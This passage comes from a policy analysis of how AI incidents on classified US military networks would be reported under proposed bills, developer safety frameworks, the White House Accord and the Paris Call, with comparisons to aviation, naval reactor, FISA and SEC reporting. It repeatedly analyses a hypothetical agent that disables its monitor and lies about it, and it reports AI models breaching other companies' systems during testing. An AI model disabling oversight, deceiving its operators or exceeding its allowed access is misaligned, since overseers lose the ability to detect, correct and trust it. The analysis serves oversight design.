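The best argument for self-reporting comes from the same episode. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice until Anthropic told them, and without self-reporting, people outside the company might never have known. Developers also have the expertise to tell a harmless glitch from a sign of a more serious problem, and the Pentagon would struggle to hire enough people to replace them.

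Self-reporting therefore seems necessary but is not enough. Outsiders need a way to check what companies report, as METR and Redwood Research did after the Hugging Face incident. The 90-day certification makes lying riskier, but it does not help anyone detect honest mistakes. Neither the House draft nor section 5 of Gillibrand's bill gives an independent investigator the right to inspect a company's records.

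On classified networks, the government would often be reporting on itself too. A command that holds the logs has reason to play down a failure, especially if it approved the model's use or ignored a warning. Requiring companies to hire better auditors would not solve this, because the auditors could not see the logs either.

### The customer receives the reports

In all three proposals, reports go to the Pentagon, which is also the customer. This has advantages, since the Pentagon already has secure channels and cleared staff and can switch a model off. It also has a strong interest in learning about errors and sabotage, because it suffers the consequences if a faulty model fails in battle.

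The Department has less interest in a report that would embarrass it or slow down a programme it values. The under secretary who would receive reports under Gillibrand's bill also heads the office that has been negotiating with AI companies and replacing Claude on classified networks. A contractor with an incident to report might wonder whether he would treat it as a safety warning or as a sign of an unreliable supplier. The seven-day notice to Congress would help, because the Department could not lawfully keep a covered incident to itself.

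None of the proposals would make individual reports public. The unclassified version of the House programme's annual report could become public, but it would contain totals and trends, which might show that agents often disable monitors but not which agents do so. The Pentagon has removed links to its weapons-test reports, so there is no guarantee that even this unclassified version would be public.

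Other AI companies and civilian users would also depend on the Pentagon to pass on warnings. A bill summarised in the House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* could help by having NIST run a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of AI flaws. A developer that reproduced a fault on an unclassified copy of its model could report it there, if its contract allowed. California could accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own, but Gillibrand's bill would not release developers from state law because it expressly leaves other reporting duties intact.

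### How would the bills handle the four events?

Event A, in which an agent disables its monitor and lies about it, would be much harder to leave unreported. The agent has operated outside its approved guardrails, so the House draft would require a prompt report to the central official, whoever ran the network. Gillibrand's bill might require a report within 72 hours, because the agent manipulated a monitoring system. If lawyers decided that this category covers only attacks by people, the bill would still require a report of the agent's deception within seven days. Either deadline would start only if the developer or another covered contractor found out about the incident. If the command discovered it first, the Department would have to tell Congress, but the developer might still hear nothing. The Banks–Gillibrand bill also covers evaded safeguards and unprompted actions, for companies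 with large enough contracts.

The mistaken strike in Event B fits the House draft well. The 60 deaths are unintended harm, and the official could investigate the model's part in them. Even if the officers who approved the strike caused the harm, rather than the model, the wrong nomination could count as a near miss or as a failure that degraded the mission.

The Senate bills are less suited to Event B, because an ordinary error is neither a security breach nor an obvious case of concerning behaviour. But section 3 of Gillibrand's bill would require a senior official to confirm that an AI system kept logs good enough for an investigation before the military could use it to support lethal targeting. After a strike like the one at Minab, those logs would give investigators a better chance of finding out whether a model had recommended the target.

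Both Senate bills explicitly list the theft of model weights (Event D) and require a report within 72 hours of discovery. It is unclear whether the House draft covers the theft, because it defines an incident by what an AI system does, and here a person stole the system. The weakness that the thief exploited would probably count as a reportable vulnerability, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding theft to its definition of an incident.

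Event C would remain the hardest to report. Section 6 of Gillibrand's bill would ban many uses of AI to track or profile people in the United States and restrict the use of commercially available data to get around privacy law. But section 5, which lists seven kinds of incident that contractors must report, does not include breaking that ban. The official in Event C had authorised access and the model worked as designed, so nobody stole anything and the safeguards may not have failed. The secretary could add such cases under the seventh category, but contractors would then have to report on the secretary's own department.

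The argument is stronger under the House draft, because the model arguably operated outside its "legal" guardrails. The Department could answer that the official, not the AI system, broke the law. A cleared engineer who noticed the surveillance could still try the protected channel, but the report would go to an official of the department doing the spying. Congress could close the gap by defining unlawful use as a covered incident and requiring the Department to send those reports to its inspector general as well.

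## What do developers' safety frameworks and public pledges promise?

Even where no law requires a report, a developer may have promised, in a safety framework or public pledge, to tell someone about an incident. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its models. A pledge is a shorter statement that several companies sign, usually at a government's invitation. Both mostly cover how a developer manages risk in general, with much less on whom it will tell when a particular model fails.

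### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, by which the company means the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes what the company's models can do, how they behave and what safeguards they have, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

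It is unclear whether Risk Reports must cover Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. They must cover "all publicly deployed models", as well as models used inside Anthropic that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The policy contrasts public deployment with internal deployment, so "publicly" could mean "outside the company", which would include Claude Gov. Anthropic could instead argue that Claude Gov is not publicly deployed because the public can't use it. The first reading makes more sense, because under the second, a model that helps to select military targets could get less scrutiny than one that helps Anthropic's own programmers. Anthropic can add other models to a report voluntarily, so it could settle the question without changing the policy.

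One of the policy's risk categories covers models that people trust with sensitive assets and that could commit sabotage, making a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to arise first inside AI companies, but says it "may come to apply to AI systems deployed within government". The military was already using Claude on classified networks when this version of the policy took effect, though Anthropic may have had more autonomous systems in mind.

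Anthropic's policy has no section on reporting incidents, but the company handles legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents. One of these, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers Anthropic's response to safety incidents. The company published it in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53.

An incident could still appear in a Risk Report, which must include evidence about how models behave and any noteworthy departures from the safeguards Anthropic described earlier. If Anthropic learned that Claude had disabled a monitor and lied about it, it could hardly leave that out of an honest assessment of the model. But the next report might be six months away, and Anthropic would need permission to use anything classified.

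The full Risk Report goes to Anthropic's board, at least 200 employees and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors. The public gets a redacted version. The requirement to show 200 employees an unredacted report is hard to meet for classified incidents, because few of those employees are likely to have both a clearance and a need to know. Anthropic would have to keep the classified details in a separate document, so most readers of the "unredacted" report, like the public, would not see them.

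Anthropic may redact the public version to comply with "national security restrictions, or contractual obligations with third parties", among other reasons. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to explain it briefly. This is stricter than SB 53, which requires a developer to describe a redaction only as far as the reason for it allows. The promise could be hard to keep, because readers who saw a gap marked "national security" in a chapter on agents that disable monitors could guess what had happened.

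Anthropic must commission a full external review of a report if the report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions omit something a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic. They have 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether the redactions are justified. But Anthropic can withhold anything the law forbids it to share with them, so a reviewer without a clearance would not see classified details.

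In April, the trust gained the power to request an external review, according to Anthropic's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The trust could ask a reviewer to check whether a Risk Report clearly states which deployments it leaves out. The reviewer would not need a security clearance to do this.

Two of the policy's less prominent provisions may be more useful for classified work. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it. That officer could object to a classified contract that gave Anthropic no way to hear about serious malfunctions. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic must promptly tell its board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. But this channel is for Anthropic's own breaches, and Event A could happen without one.

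### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) commits the company to publishing test results and its reasons for major releases. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. If a model reaches one of these levels and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, the company aims to inform the appropriate government authorities.

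xAI, now part of SpaceX, made a more direct promise about emergencies in its August 2025 risk framework. If xAI learned of an imminent threat of a very harmful event, including loss of control, it would notify law enforcement. It might also cut off the users involved or temporarily shut down the model.

| Framework | Whom the company undertakes to tell | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Board, trust and at least 200 employees; outside reviewers in some cases; the public, through redacted reports | Information restricted by law or contract, trade secrets, private data and details that others could use to cause harm |
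| OpenAI (April 2025) | The public, when it makes a major release | Details it needs to protect for safety or intellectual property |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Government authorities, if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | Proprietary and sensitive information |
| xAI (August 2025) | Law enforcement, if a very harmful event is imminent | Details it needs to protect for public safety, national security or intellectual property |

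The three older documents may not reflect the companies' current commitments. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

Google DeepMind's promise depends on a model's capabilities, so a model could fail badly on a classified network without triggering it. xAI's promise is triggered by events, and the FBI has staff with security clearances who could receive the details. But xAI could keep its promise only if it knew about the emergency, and it could shut the model down only if the Pentagon had left it a way to do so.

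### Do published reports cover government versions?

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. The results could still differ, because Anthropic designed Claude Gov to refuse fewer requests involving classified material.

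SB 53 gives outsiders a stronger basis for asking, because it requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, and the Pentagon is a third party. A government version delivered in 2026 could therefore require a report even if no member of the public can use it. Providing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so the Pentagon's own tests would not trigger the duty.

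The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact this information for national security but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

A developer could argue that a modified model does not need a separate report. The developer's own framework sets the criteria for when one is required, and the developer might decide that a version that differs mainly in what it refuses does not meet them. It could also cite a conflicting term in its federal contract. Any report it did publish would describe the model at release, so it would cover tests but not later failures on a classified network.

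### Could a claim of "no incidents" mislead?

If a developer has no access to the logs from its classified deployments, it could honestly state in its next safety report that it had no serious incidents that year, whether those deployments had no failures or fifty. Readers would probably assume that the developer had checked the classified deployments too.

SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own framework. The ban exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances, which should protect a developer that explains what it could not see. A developer that knew about a serious classified incident and still claimed to have had none would have a much weaker defence, because even if secrecy rules forbade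 it to disclose the incident, they would not require it to make a false statement.

Many misleading claims would fall outside the ban because they don't concern catastrophic risk as the law defines it. For example, if a targeting model often made mistakes that officers caught, a claim of "no incidents" could give a false impression of the model's reliability.

A simple remedy is for the developer to state in every report that its count covers only deployments whose logs it can read. The statement should be there from the start, because if it first appeared after Event A, readers might work out that something had happened. It would be less likely to need the Pentagon's approval if it described the company's review process without mentioning any contract.

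### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The two-page document calls for four layers of oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

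- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure someone fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

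The clause on hacking followed the summer's break-ins by AI models. In August, Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

The original Accord had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force in December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

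The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

In the four layers as Mascellino describes them, information about a failure goes up to the company's board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and they could use those meetings to warn each other. But none of the layers requires a company to tell a regulator, a customer or the public about an incident.

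The layers apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models", and neither Mascellino nor Stan mentions an exception for classified work. On a natural reading, a model on a Secret network is deployed, so the controls should cover it. But Anthropic could not have monitored alignment on a network it couldn't access, so it would have had to renegotiate access or leave those deployments out. OpenAI says it runs the safeguards around its models on classified networks, which puts it in a better position to comply.

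Of the eight companies with Pentagon agreements for classified networks, SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have signed the Accord. The other four, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection, have not, and neither has Palantir, which is outside that group. Several of the companies most likely to hold or handle the relevant logs have therefore made none of these promises.

### Would the auditors have clearances?

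None of the published commitments Stan lists requires an auditor to hold a security clearance. An auditor without a clearance could examine how a developer trains its models and tests them before delivery, but could not read the log from Event A.

However trustworthy an audit firm is, a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for a clearance, and the firm must need access for specific classified work. Anthropic's clearance took 18 months. A firm new to classified work that was hired this December and took as long couldn't do its first classified audit until mid-2028. A large consulting firm with cleared staff could start sooner, but the agency would still have to accept that those staff had a need to know.

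The leaders of the White House task force could help. The chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, runs the office that sets government-wide policy on clearances. One vice chair, Emil Michael, runs the Pentagon office that has been negotiating with AI companies. They could agree to sponsor auditors for clearances and to write the auditors' access into the contracts. But they also lead agencies that use these models, so they might be reluctant to let an auditor investigate how their own staff contributed to a failure.

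Even an auditor with a clearance might not be very independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the promise with audits of very different quality. The criticism is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

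Her warning about narrow audits applies especially well to classified systems. If an audit leaves out major risks, customers may mistake its limited result for a general endorsement. For example, an auditor might examine only a developer's public products and conclude that its controls work. Readers could then assume that the conclusion covered military versions nobody had checked.

Desai recommends that every report state its scope and limitations. For an AI developer, this could mean stating whether the auditor examined any deployments on classified networks. Since the Pentagon has already named the companies involved, this would usually reveal little that isn't already public, and readers could see whether the companies had found a way to include classified work or had left it out.

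### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web. The Call comes closer than the Accord to a promise about incidents, because its signatories agree to share alerts about serious ones. It also promises outside testing "where appropriate", but sets no deadlines.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris pledge, while Google, Meta and the US government did not. Microsoft's signature is useful in principle because the company hosts classified cloud systems for the government and might learn of a failure that the model's developer could not see. But the pledge gives companies no new right to share classified US information, and the United States has not committed under it to authorise such sharing.

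A signatory could more easily share an alert about the same flaw in its public model, but it would first have to reproduce the flaw there, which could take days or months. A flaw that appeared only in a government version might never lead to an alert.

### Are cleared staff a good substitute for outside checks?

OpenAI made the most detailed public case for relying on a developer's own cleared staff. It argued that other companies had reduced their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on written usage policies. OpenAI said it would not supply a model with its "guardrails off" and that its cleared safety researchers would help improve the systems over time.

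A researcher who works with a system every week has an advantage over an annual auditor, because they can notice small changes in its behaviour, ask the operators what happened and help to fix the model. Operators may also be more willing to admit a mistake to a colleague than to an inspector. An outsider who sees one alarming log could easily misunderstand it, especially if they don't know the mission.

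The arrangement also gives the developer a chance to discover an incident, a chance Anthropic did not have. The public is clearly safer with cleared company researchers than with no researchers at all.

Critics can still object that nobody outside OpenAI and the Pentagon can confirm that the arrangement works. OpenAI wrote that its system would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. By "independently", OpenAI meant without relying on the Pentagon, but an auditor would also take the word to mean independence from OpenAI.

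The company's researchers would be judging their employer's product and the behaviour of an important customer, which also decides whether they keep their clearances. These conflicts of interest give even honest researchers reasons to hesitate before reporting an ambiguous problem, and many early warning signs are ambiguous.

The summer's break-ins suggest that outside scrutiny helps even when the staff are capable and have all the evidence. Anthropic missed its fourth incident in its own search and found it only while preparing records for METR.

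The government's secrecy about its own standards makes outside checks even harder, because outsiders can't compare a developer's claims with those standards. According to Nolan, the White House refused in August to publish the framework it uses to evaluate AI models, although it had gone through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies.

Company researchers can find and fix faults quickly, while outside auditors can tell other people how far to trust the researchers' account. An auditor with security clearance could do this without publishing any secrets. It could read a sample of the classified logs, check whether the developer and the agency had handled the failures properly, and publish a short unclassified opinion that the agency had reviewed in advance. If the agency insisted on cutting an unfavourable finding, the auditor could refuse to sign the opinion.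 Outsiders could then suspect a problem when no opinion appeared, provided the companies had announced the audit beforehand.

Using cleared auditors would require the Pentagon's consent, which it has little reason to offer unasked. The Accord's signatories could ask for it jointly. OpenAI has already negotiated on other companies' behalf, by asking the Pentagon to offer the same contract terms to every AI company.

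### What do the promises mean for the four events?

The Accord's internal controls are supposed to catch behaviour like Event A, in which an agent disables its monitor and hides this. If OpenAI supplied the model and its researchers could read the agent's log, the company's internal team should learn of the event, make sure someone fixed the cause and report to the board committee. Under Anthropic's former arrangements, the company would probably never find out. In either case, the rest of the industry would depend on a voluntary warning, and signatories to the Paris Call have promised one only for incidents they consider serious.

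The frameworks are a poor fit for the targeting error in Event B, which kills 60 people. Anthropic's policy concentrates on chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models and the automation of research. A model that accidentally identifies a civilian building as a military one fits none of these categories. The Accord's controls cover a model's capabilities as well as its alignment, so a company could choose to include targeting reliability. The company's auditor would need access to the classified evidence to judge whether those controls had worked.

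OpenAI has made a promise relevant to the illegal surveillance in Event C, because mass domestic surveillance is one of its red lines. Its classifiers might detect large-scale monitoring but could miss an official monitoring a few people. If OpenAI detected the surveillance, it could confront the Department or end the contract. It has not publicly promised to tell Congress, an inspector general or the people under surveillance. Anthropic addresses this kind of misuse in its usage policy, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a Risk Report might not mention the surveillance.

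Event D, the theft of a model's weights, is closer to what the frameworks mainly address. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers protect weights against theft, with much stronger security for more dangerous models. If someone stole Claude's weights from a classified server and Anthropic found out, the theft would undermine what the company had written about its security. The next Risk Report should address that as far as the law allowed. Other developers would want to know much sooner, since the thief might use the same method against them.

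## How do other fields report accidents in secret programmes?

Secret programmes in other fields have had accidents for decades, and the US government has several ways of reporting them. Officials follow set rules on whom to tell and what to publish when a military drone crashes at an undisclosed location, a submarine's reactor leaks, an intelligence agency breaks a surveillance rule, or hackers steal records important to national security from a telephone company. These rules could guide AI incident reporting, but none was written for a product that can run on a Secret network and on millions of phones at the same time.

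### Military aviation investigates twice

After a serious crash, the US Air Force usually holds two inquiries. The first, the safety investigation, exists only to prevent another accident. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality for some kinds of accident, and service members who misuse privileged material can face military discipline. A mechanic can therefore admit to skipping a check without giving evidence to a disciplinary board. Only people working on accident prevention may see witnesses' confidential statements and the investigators' analysis and recommendations.

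The second inquiry, the accident investigation, produces a report for families, courts, Congress and the public. The U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019) keeps the two inquiries separate. The safety board gives the accident board its factual evidence but no privileged material, and most accident-board members who see privileged material must leave the board. The public report on an aircraft accident gives the facts and the board president's opinion of the cause. It may not contain recommendations, so readers don't learn what the safety investigators wanted the Air Force to change.

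If an aircraft or mission is classified, fewer people may read the results of an accident investigation. Air Force safety investigators must make every effort to keep their reports unclassified, because the accident database runs on an unclassified network and reaches a much wider audience. They send classified reports over a secure network to commanders and safety chiefs, and the other requirements still apply. For the most serious accidents, they must send a first message within a day and a final one within 48 days.

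If the accident board's opinion about the cause depends on classified evidence, the board can put that evidence in a separate addendum, but the unclassified report must disclose that the addendum exists. A manufacturer's trade secrets don't qualify for an addendum. Under the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 2254*, people can also request unclassified facts before the final report appears, and the service must release them if certain conditions hold.

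On 31 August 2025, a $23.6 million MQ-9A Reaper drone crashed in US Central Command's region, which includes the Middle East. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026) withholds the exact location but gives the cause, a chafed wire in the fuel control unit that starved the engine of fuel. Other Reaper operators can check their wiring without knowing where the drone crashed. A notice about Event A could leave out the mission in the same way. But the Air Force took almost a year to publish the cause, which would be far too slow for a fault in a widely used AI model.

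The public learns much less when the aircraft itself is secret. Lieutenant Colonel Eric Schultz died in a crash on a Nevada test range on 5 September 2017. Nellis Air Force Base's *Nevada Test and Training Range Accident* (2017), published three days later, did not name the type of aircraft. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Air Force pilot killed in crash 100 miles northwest of Nellis base* (2017) reported that a spokeswoman said the type was classified. No accident report appears to be public.

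Even a good investigation prevents accidents only if someone acts on it. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that 28 identified safety risks specific to the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane, were unresolved as of June 2025. Their median age was about nine years. The programme office had not passed on findings from earlier gearbox risk assessments before a crash in November 2023 killed all eight people on board. The services that fly the Osprey went five years without a joint meeting to share emergency procedures.

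Privilege can also keep information from people who have good reason to see it. In July 2024, the House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that the Pentagon was refusing to give it any safety investigations of Osprey crashes, which had killed more than 60 service members since 1992. The committee had offered to read documents in private.

Separating lessons from blame would still be useful for AI, mainly because investigators would need honest accounts from the people around the model. A log records what an agent did, but investigators would need to ask an administrator why the agent had permission to stop its monitor. The administrator might not answer honestly if the answer could end a career, and an integrator might keep quiet if it feared losing a contract. Confidential interviews would make it easier for them to speak openly, while a second inquiry could deal with responsibility.

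The protection should not cover Event C, because an official who knowingly spied on Americans did not have an accident. The Air Force makes a similar distinction. If it opens a criminal investigation, the criminal investigation takes precedence over the safety investigation until investigators have ruled out a crime as the cause.

### Naval reactors regulate themselves

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses America's civilian power reactors but not the ones in Navy submarines and aircraft carriers. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, oversees those reactors' design, safety and crew training. It is a joint organisation of the Navy and the Energy Department. Ships and shipyards report problems to its director, who serves for eight years, much longer than most military officers stay in one post.

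Naval Reactors publishes annual reports on harbour radioactivity and workers' radiation exposure. By its account, its ships have for decades released less than 0.002 curies of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year within 12 miles of shore, a tiny amount. The reactor designs, operating records and most fault reports stay secret, so outsiders can't work out how often a crew came close to an accident, though they can sample the water in a port. Figures like these would not show Event A, because nothing harmful escaped.

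In July 2008, workers at Pearl Harbor found a leaking valve on the submarine USS Houston. The Navy told Japan on 1 August, and within a week it acknowledged that the leak had probably lasted about two years and affected ports in Japan, Guam and Hawaii. It put the total radioactivity released at less than a hundred-thousandth of a curie, far too little to hurt anyone. Japanese officials had to take that figure largely on trust because the ship's records were secret.

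A 2007 case is closer to Event A. The Navy found that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped required checks on the chemistry of the reactor's cooling water for about a month and then forged the records. Through Naval Reactors' inspections, the Navy caught the deception before it did any damage, disciplined several sailors and removed the captain. The public found out in October, about a month later, and had no way of knowing whether other crews had done the same without getting caught.

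As far as outsiders can tell, the programme's safety record is excellent. It has never reported a reactor accident that harmed the public, and the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 recommended the programme to NASA as a model. Outside civilian nuclear experts review new naval reactor designs under secrecy rules. In 1991, GAO auditors with access to classified records found no significant deficiencies at the programme's laboratories and prototype sites.

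The Pentagon may not be able to regulate its own use of AI as well as Naval Reactors regulates submarine reactors. Naval Reactors controls its technology from design to disposal, whereas the Pentagon buys models that other organisations trained and may not know why they fail. Secrecy about a submarine's reactor also puts fewer civilians at risk, because no power station runs a copy of it. If a military command keeps quiet about a fault in a commercial model, millions of civilian users may remain exposed to it.

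### A court that can read the secrets

The US government must report some surveillance violations to judges who are outside the agency concerned and can read the classified details. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), federal judges on a special court approve certain kinds of intelligence collection. If the government discovers that it has broken the conditions of an approval, the court's rules require it to tell a judge immediately. It must explain what happened, what it has changed, and what it proposes to do with any information it obtained improperly. The judges can restrict or end the collection.

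A case from 2009 shows what such a court can do about a technical failure. The NSA was collecting records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, and the court had allowed it to search them only for numbers it had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. But an automated system was comparing new records every day with an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met that standard. Justice Department lawyers spotted the problem in January 2009 and reported it to the court within days, more than two and a half years after the court first approved the programme.

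In March, Judge Reggie Walton ordered the NSA to get the court's permission before each search, except in emergencies. The restriction lasted until September. The agency later explained that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. The same could easily happen with a military AI agent, which might combine one company's model with another's software and a command's own settings.

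Americans learned about the case only in September 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks and a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Since 2015, Congress has required the government to review the court's significant opinions for declassification and publish as much of them as practicable. The published opinions are often heavily redacted. If an opinion must stay secret, the government can publish an unclassified summary instead.

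The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's main weakness is that it relies on the government to describe its own conduct. In a 2011 opinion, Judge John Bates complained that the government had admitted, for the third time in less than three years, to a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme. A cleared office for AI incidents would have the same problem unless its staff could inspect the logs themselves. It would also need people who understand AI models, because it is harder to decide whether an agent's deception was a one-off than whether a search broke a rule.

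Agencies need the court's approval to keep collecting, so they could lose the programme if they report dishonestly. The judges' advantage would be hard to copy for AI, because nobody outside the executive branch approves the use of a model on a Secret network. An AI office that could receive reports but not suspend a deployment would have much less influence over a command that preferred not to report.

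### Securities law allows a delay

Rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 require a listed company to publicly disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company can wait if the attorney general determines in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The attorney general can add up to 30 more and then, in extraordinary national-security cases, up to another 60. Any delay beyond those 120 days also needs the SEC's agreement.

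A separate SEC rule bars companies from including classified information in their filings. The company instead files a statement from the relevant agency that the information is classified or that its classification is undecided. Investors therefore know that information has been left out, much as readers of an Air Force report know that a classified addendum exists.

AT&T was the first company publicly known to have used the delay. In April 2024, it learned that hackers had copied records of calls and texts covering nearly all its mobile customers, about 110 million people. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T disclosed the theft on 12 July, 84 days after learning of it. The FBI said it had used the time to help its investigation. The stolen data showed who had contacted whom, though not the content of calls, and customers did not know to take precautions until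 AT&T disclosed the theft.

Companies object that even this much disclosure helps criminals. In November 2023, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims had failed to disclose the gang's attack. Banking associations cited this kind of pressure in 2025 when they asked the SEC to repeal the rule, and they called the procedure for delaying disclosure too narrow and complicated. The Justice Department can do little to simplify the procedure in a single case, but it could approve delays faster.

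The rule might already apply to Event D if the thief took the weights from a listed company's own systems. It would be less likely to apply if the server belonged to the government, because the rule covers systems the company owns or uses.

For AI incidents generally, a time limit has a clear advantage over an exemption, because officials have to keep justifying their silence and eventually have to end it. But they must still tell the developer without delay, even when the public has to wait. AT&T knew about its own breach from the start and could secure its data before the public was told. A developer without access to the military's logs could not protect its other customers until someone told it about the flaw.

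### When secret and public users share a flaw

Military and civilian aircraft often use the same parts, so aviation has had to deal with faults common to both. The U.S. Air Force's *Participation in Military or Civil Aircraft or Space Safety Investigations* (2019) describes how the armed services warn the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civilian crashes. The military's safety centres normally remove privileged details and send both agencies information about comparable aircraft and components, based on one accident or a pattern across several.

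Civilian investigators may also join a military inquiry if the equipment has a civilian equivalent. If the inquiry involves classified material, the military should tell their agencies what clearance is necessary, so that they can send investigators who have it. When these investigators notice a hazard that needs immediate action in civil aviation, the military passes on the information "apart from its mishap context". Similarly, a hospital running AI agents could learn that a particular model may disable software that interrupts it, without learning that the warning came from an intelligence unit.

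A weakness of the arrangement is that the military decides which information would promote safety. Sharing can also fail for reasons other than secrecy. An Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) lists a lack of proactive data sharing among the safety issues that the NTSB identified at the FAA and the Army. According to FedScoop, investigators found that the FAA had missed multiple opportunities to identify the danger and that the Army was unaware of some of the risks. A duty to warn civilian users therefore needs a named person to carry it out and someone to check that the warning arrived.

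Software provides a closer parallel to a shared AI model. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years without telling Microsoft. It warned the company after someone stole the tool that exploited the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. Hackers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting at least a third of England's hospital trusts. Many victims had not installed the fix, so an earlier warning would not have protected everyone, but it would have given users years rather than weeks to install it.

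The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, in which several agencies weigh the value of secrecy against the risk to the public. The process could be extended to AI, though an AI agent's tendency to deceive its operators is probably not a "vulnerability" as the process now defines it. The incentives also differ, because an intelligence agency may want to keep a flaw in Windows secret so that it can spy on others, while a military command gains little from an unreliable agent and would usually want the developer to fix it.

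A workable AI rule could combine aviation's stripped-down warnings with the SEC's time limits. In Event A, the regional command would report within a day to a cleared office, which would immediately alert cleared staff at the developer. The developer could then change its commercial agents' default permissions while it worked on a lasting fix. The office would publish a short warning after 30 days unless a senior official outside the command certified in writing that publication would cause specific harm. Each further delay would need a new certificate. If Event A involved a risk to life, the developer's customers would need a warning much sooner.

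### Researchers' proposals for confidential reporting

Research on AI incident reporting borrows heavily from civil aviation. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and shares the lessons. The FAA, which regulates them, generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. It brought in NASA because crews were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. AI contractors may be just as reluctant to report theirs to the Pentagon, so there is a good case for having reports go to an office that neither buys nor runs models.

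In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed a system that combines mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. On a classified network, mandatory and voluntary reports could go through secure channels, but the public would make few reports because the people harmed may never learn that AI was involved.

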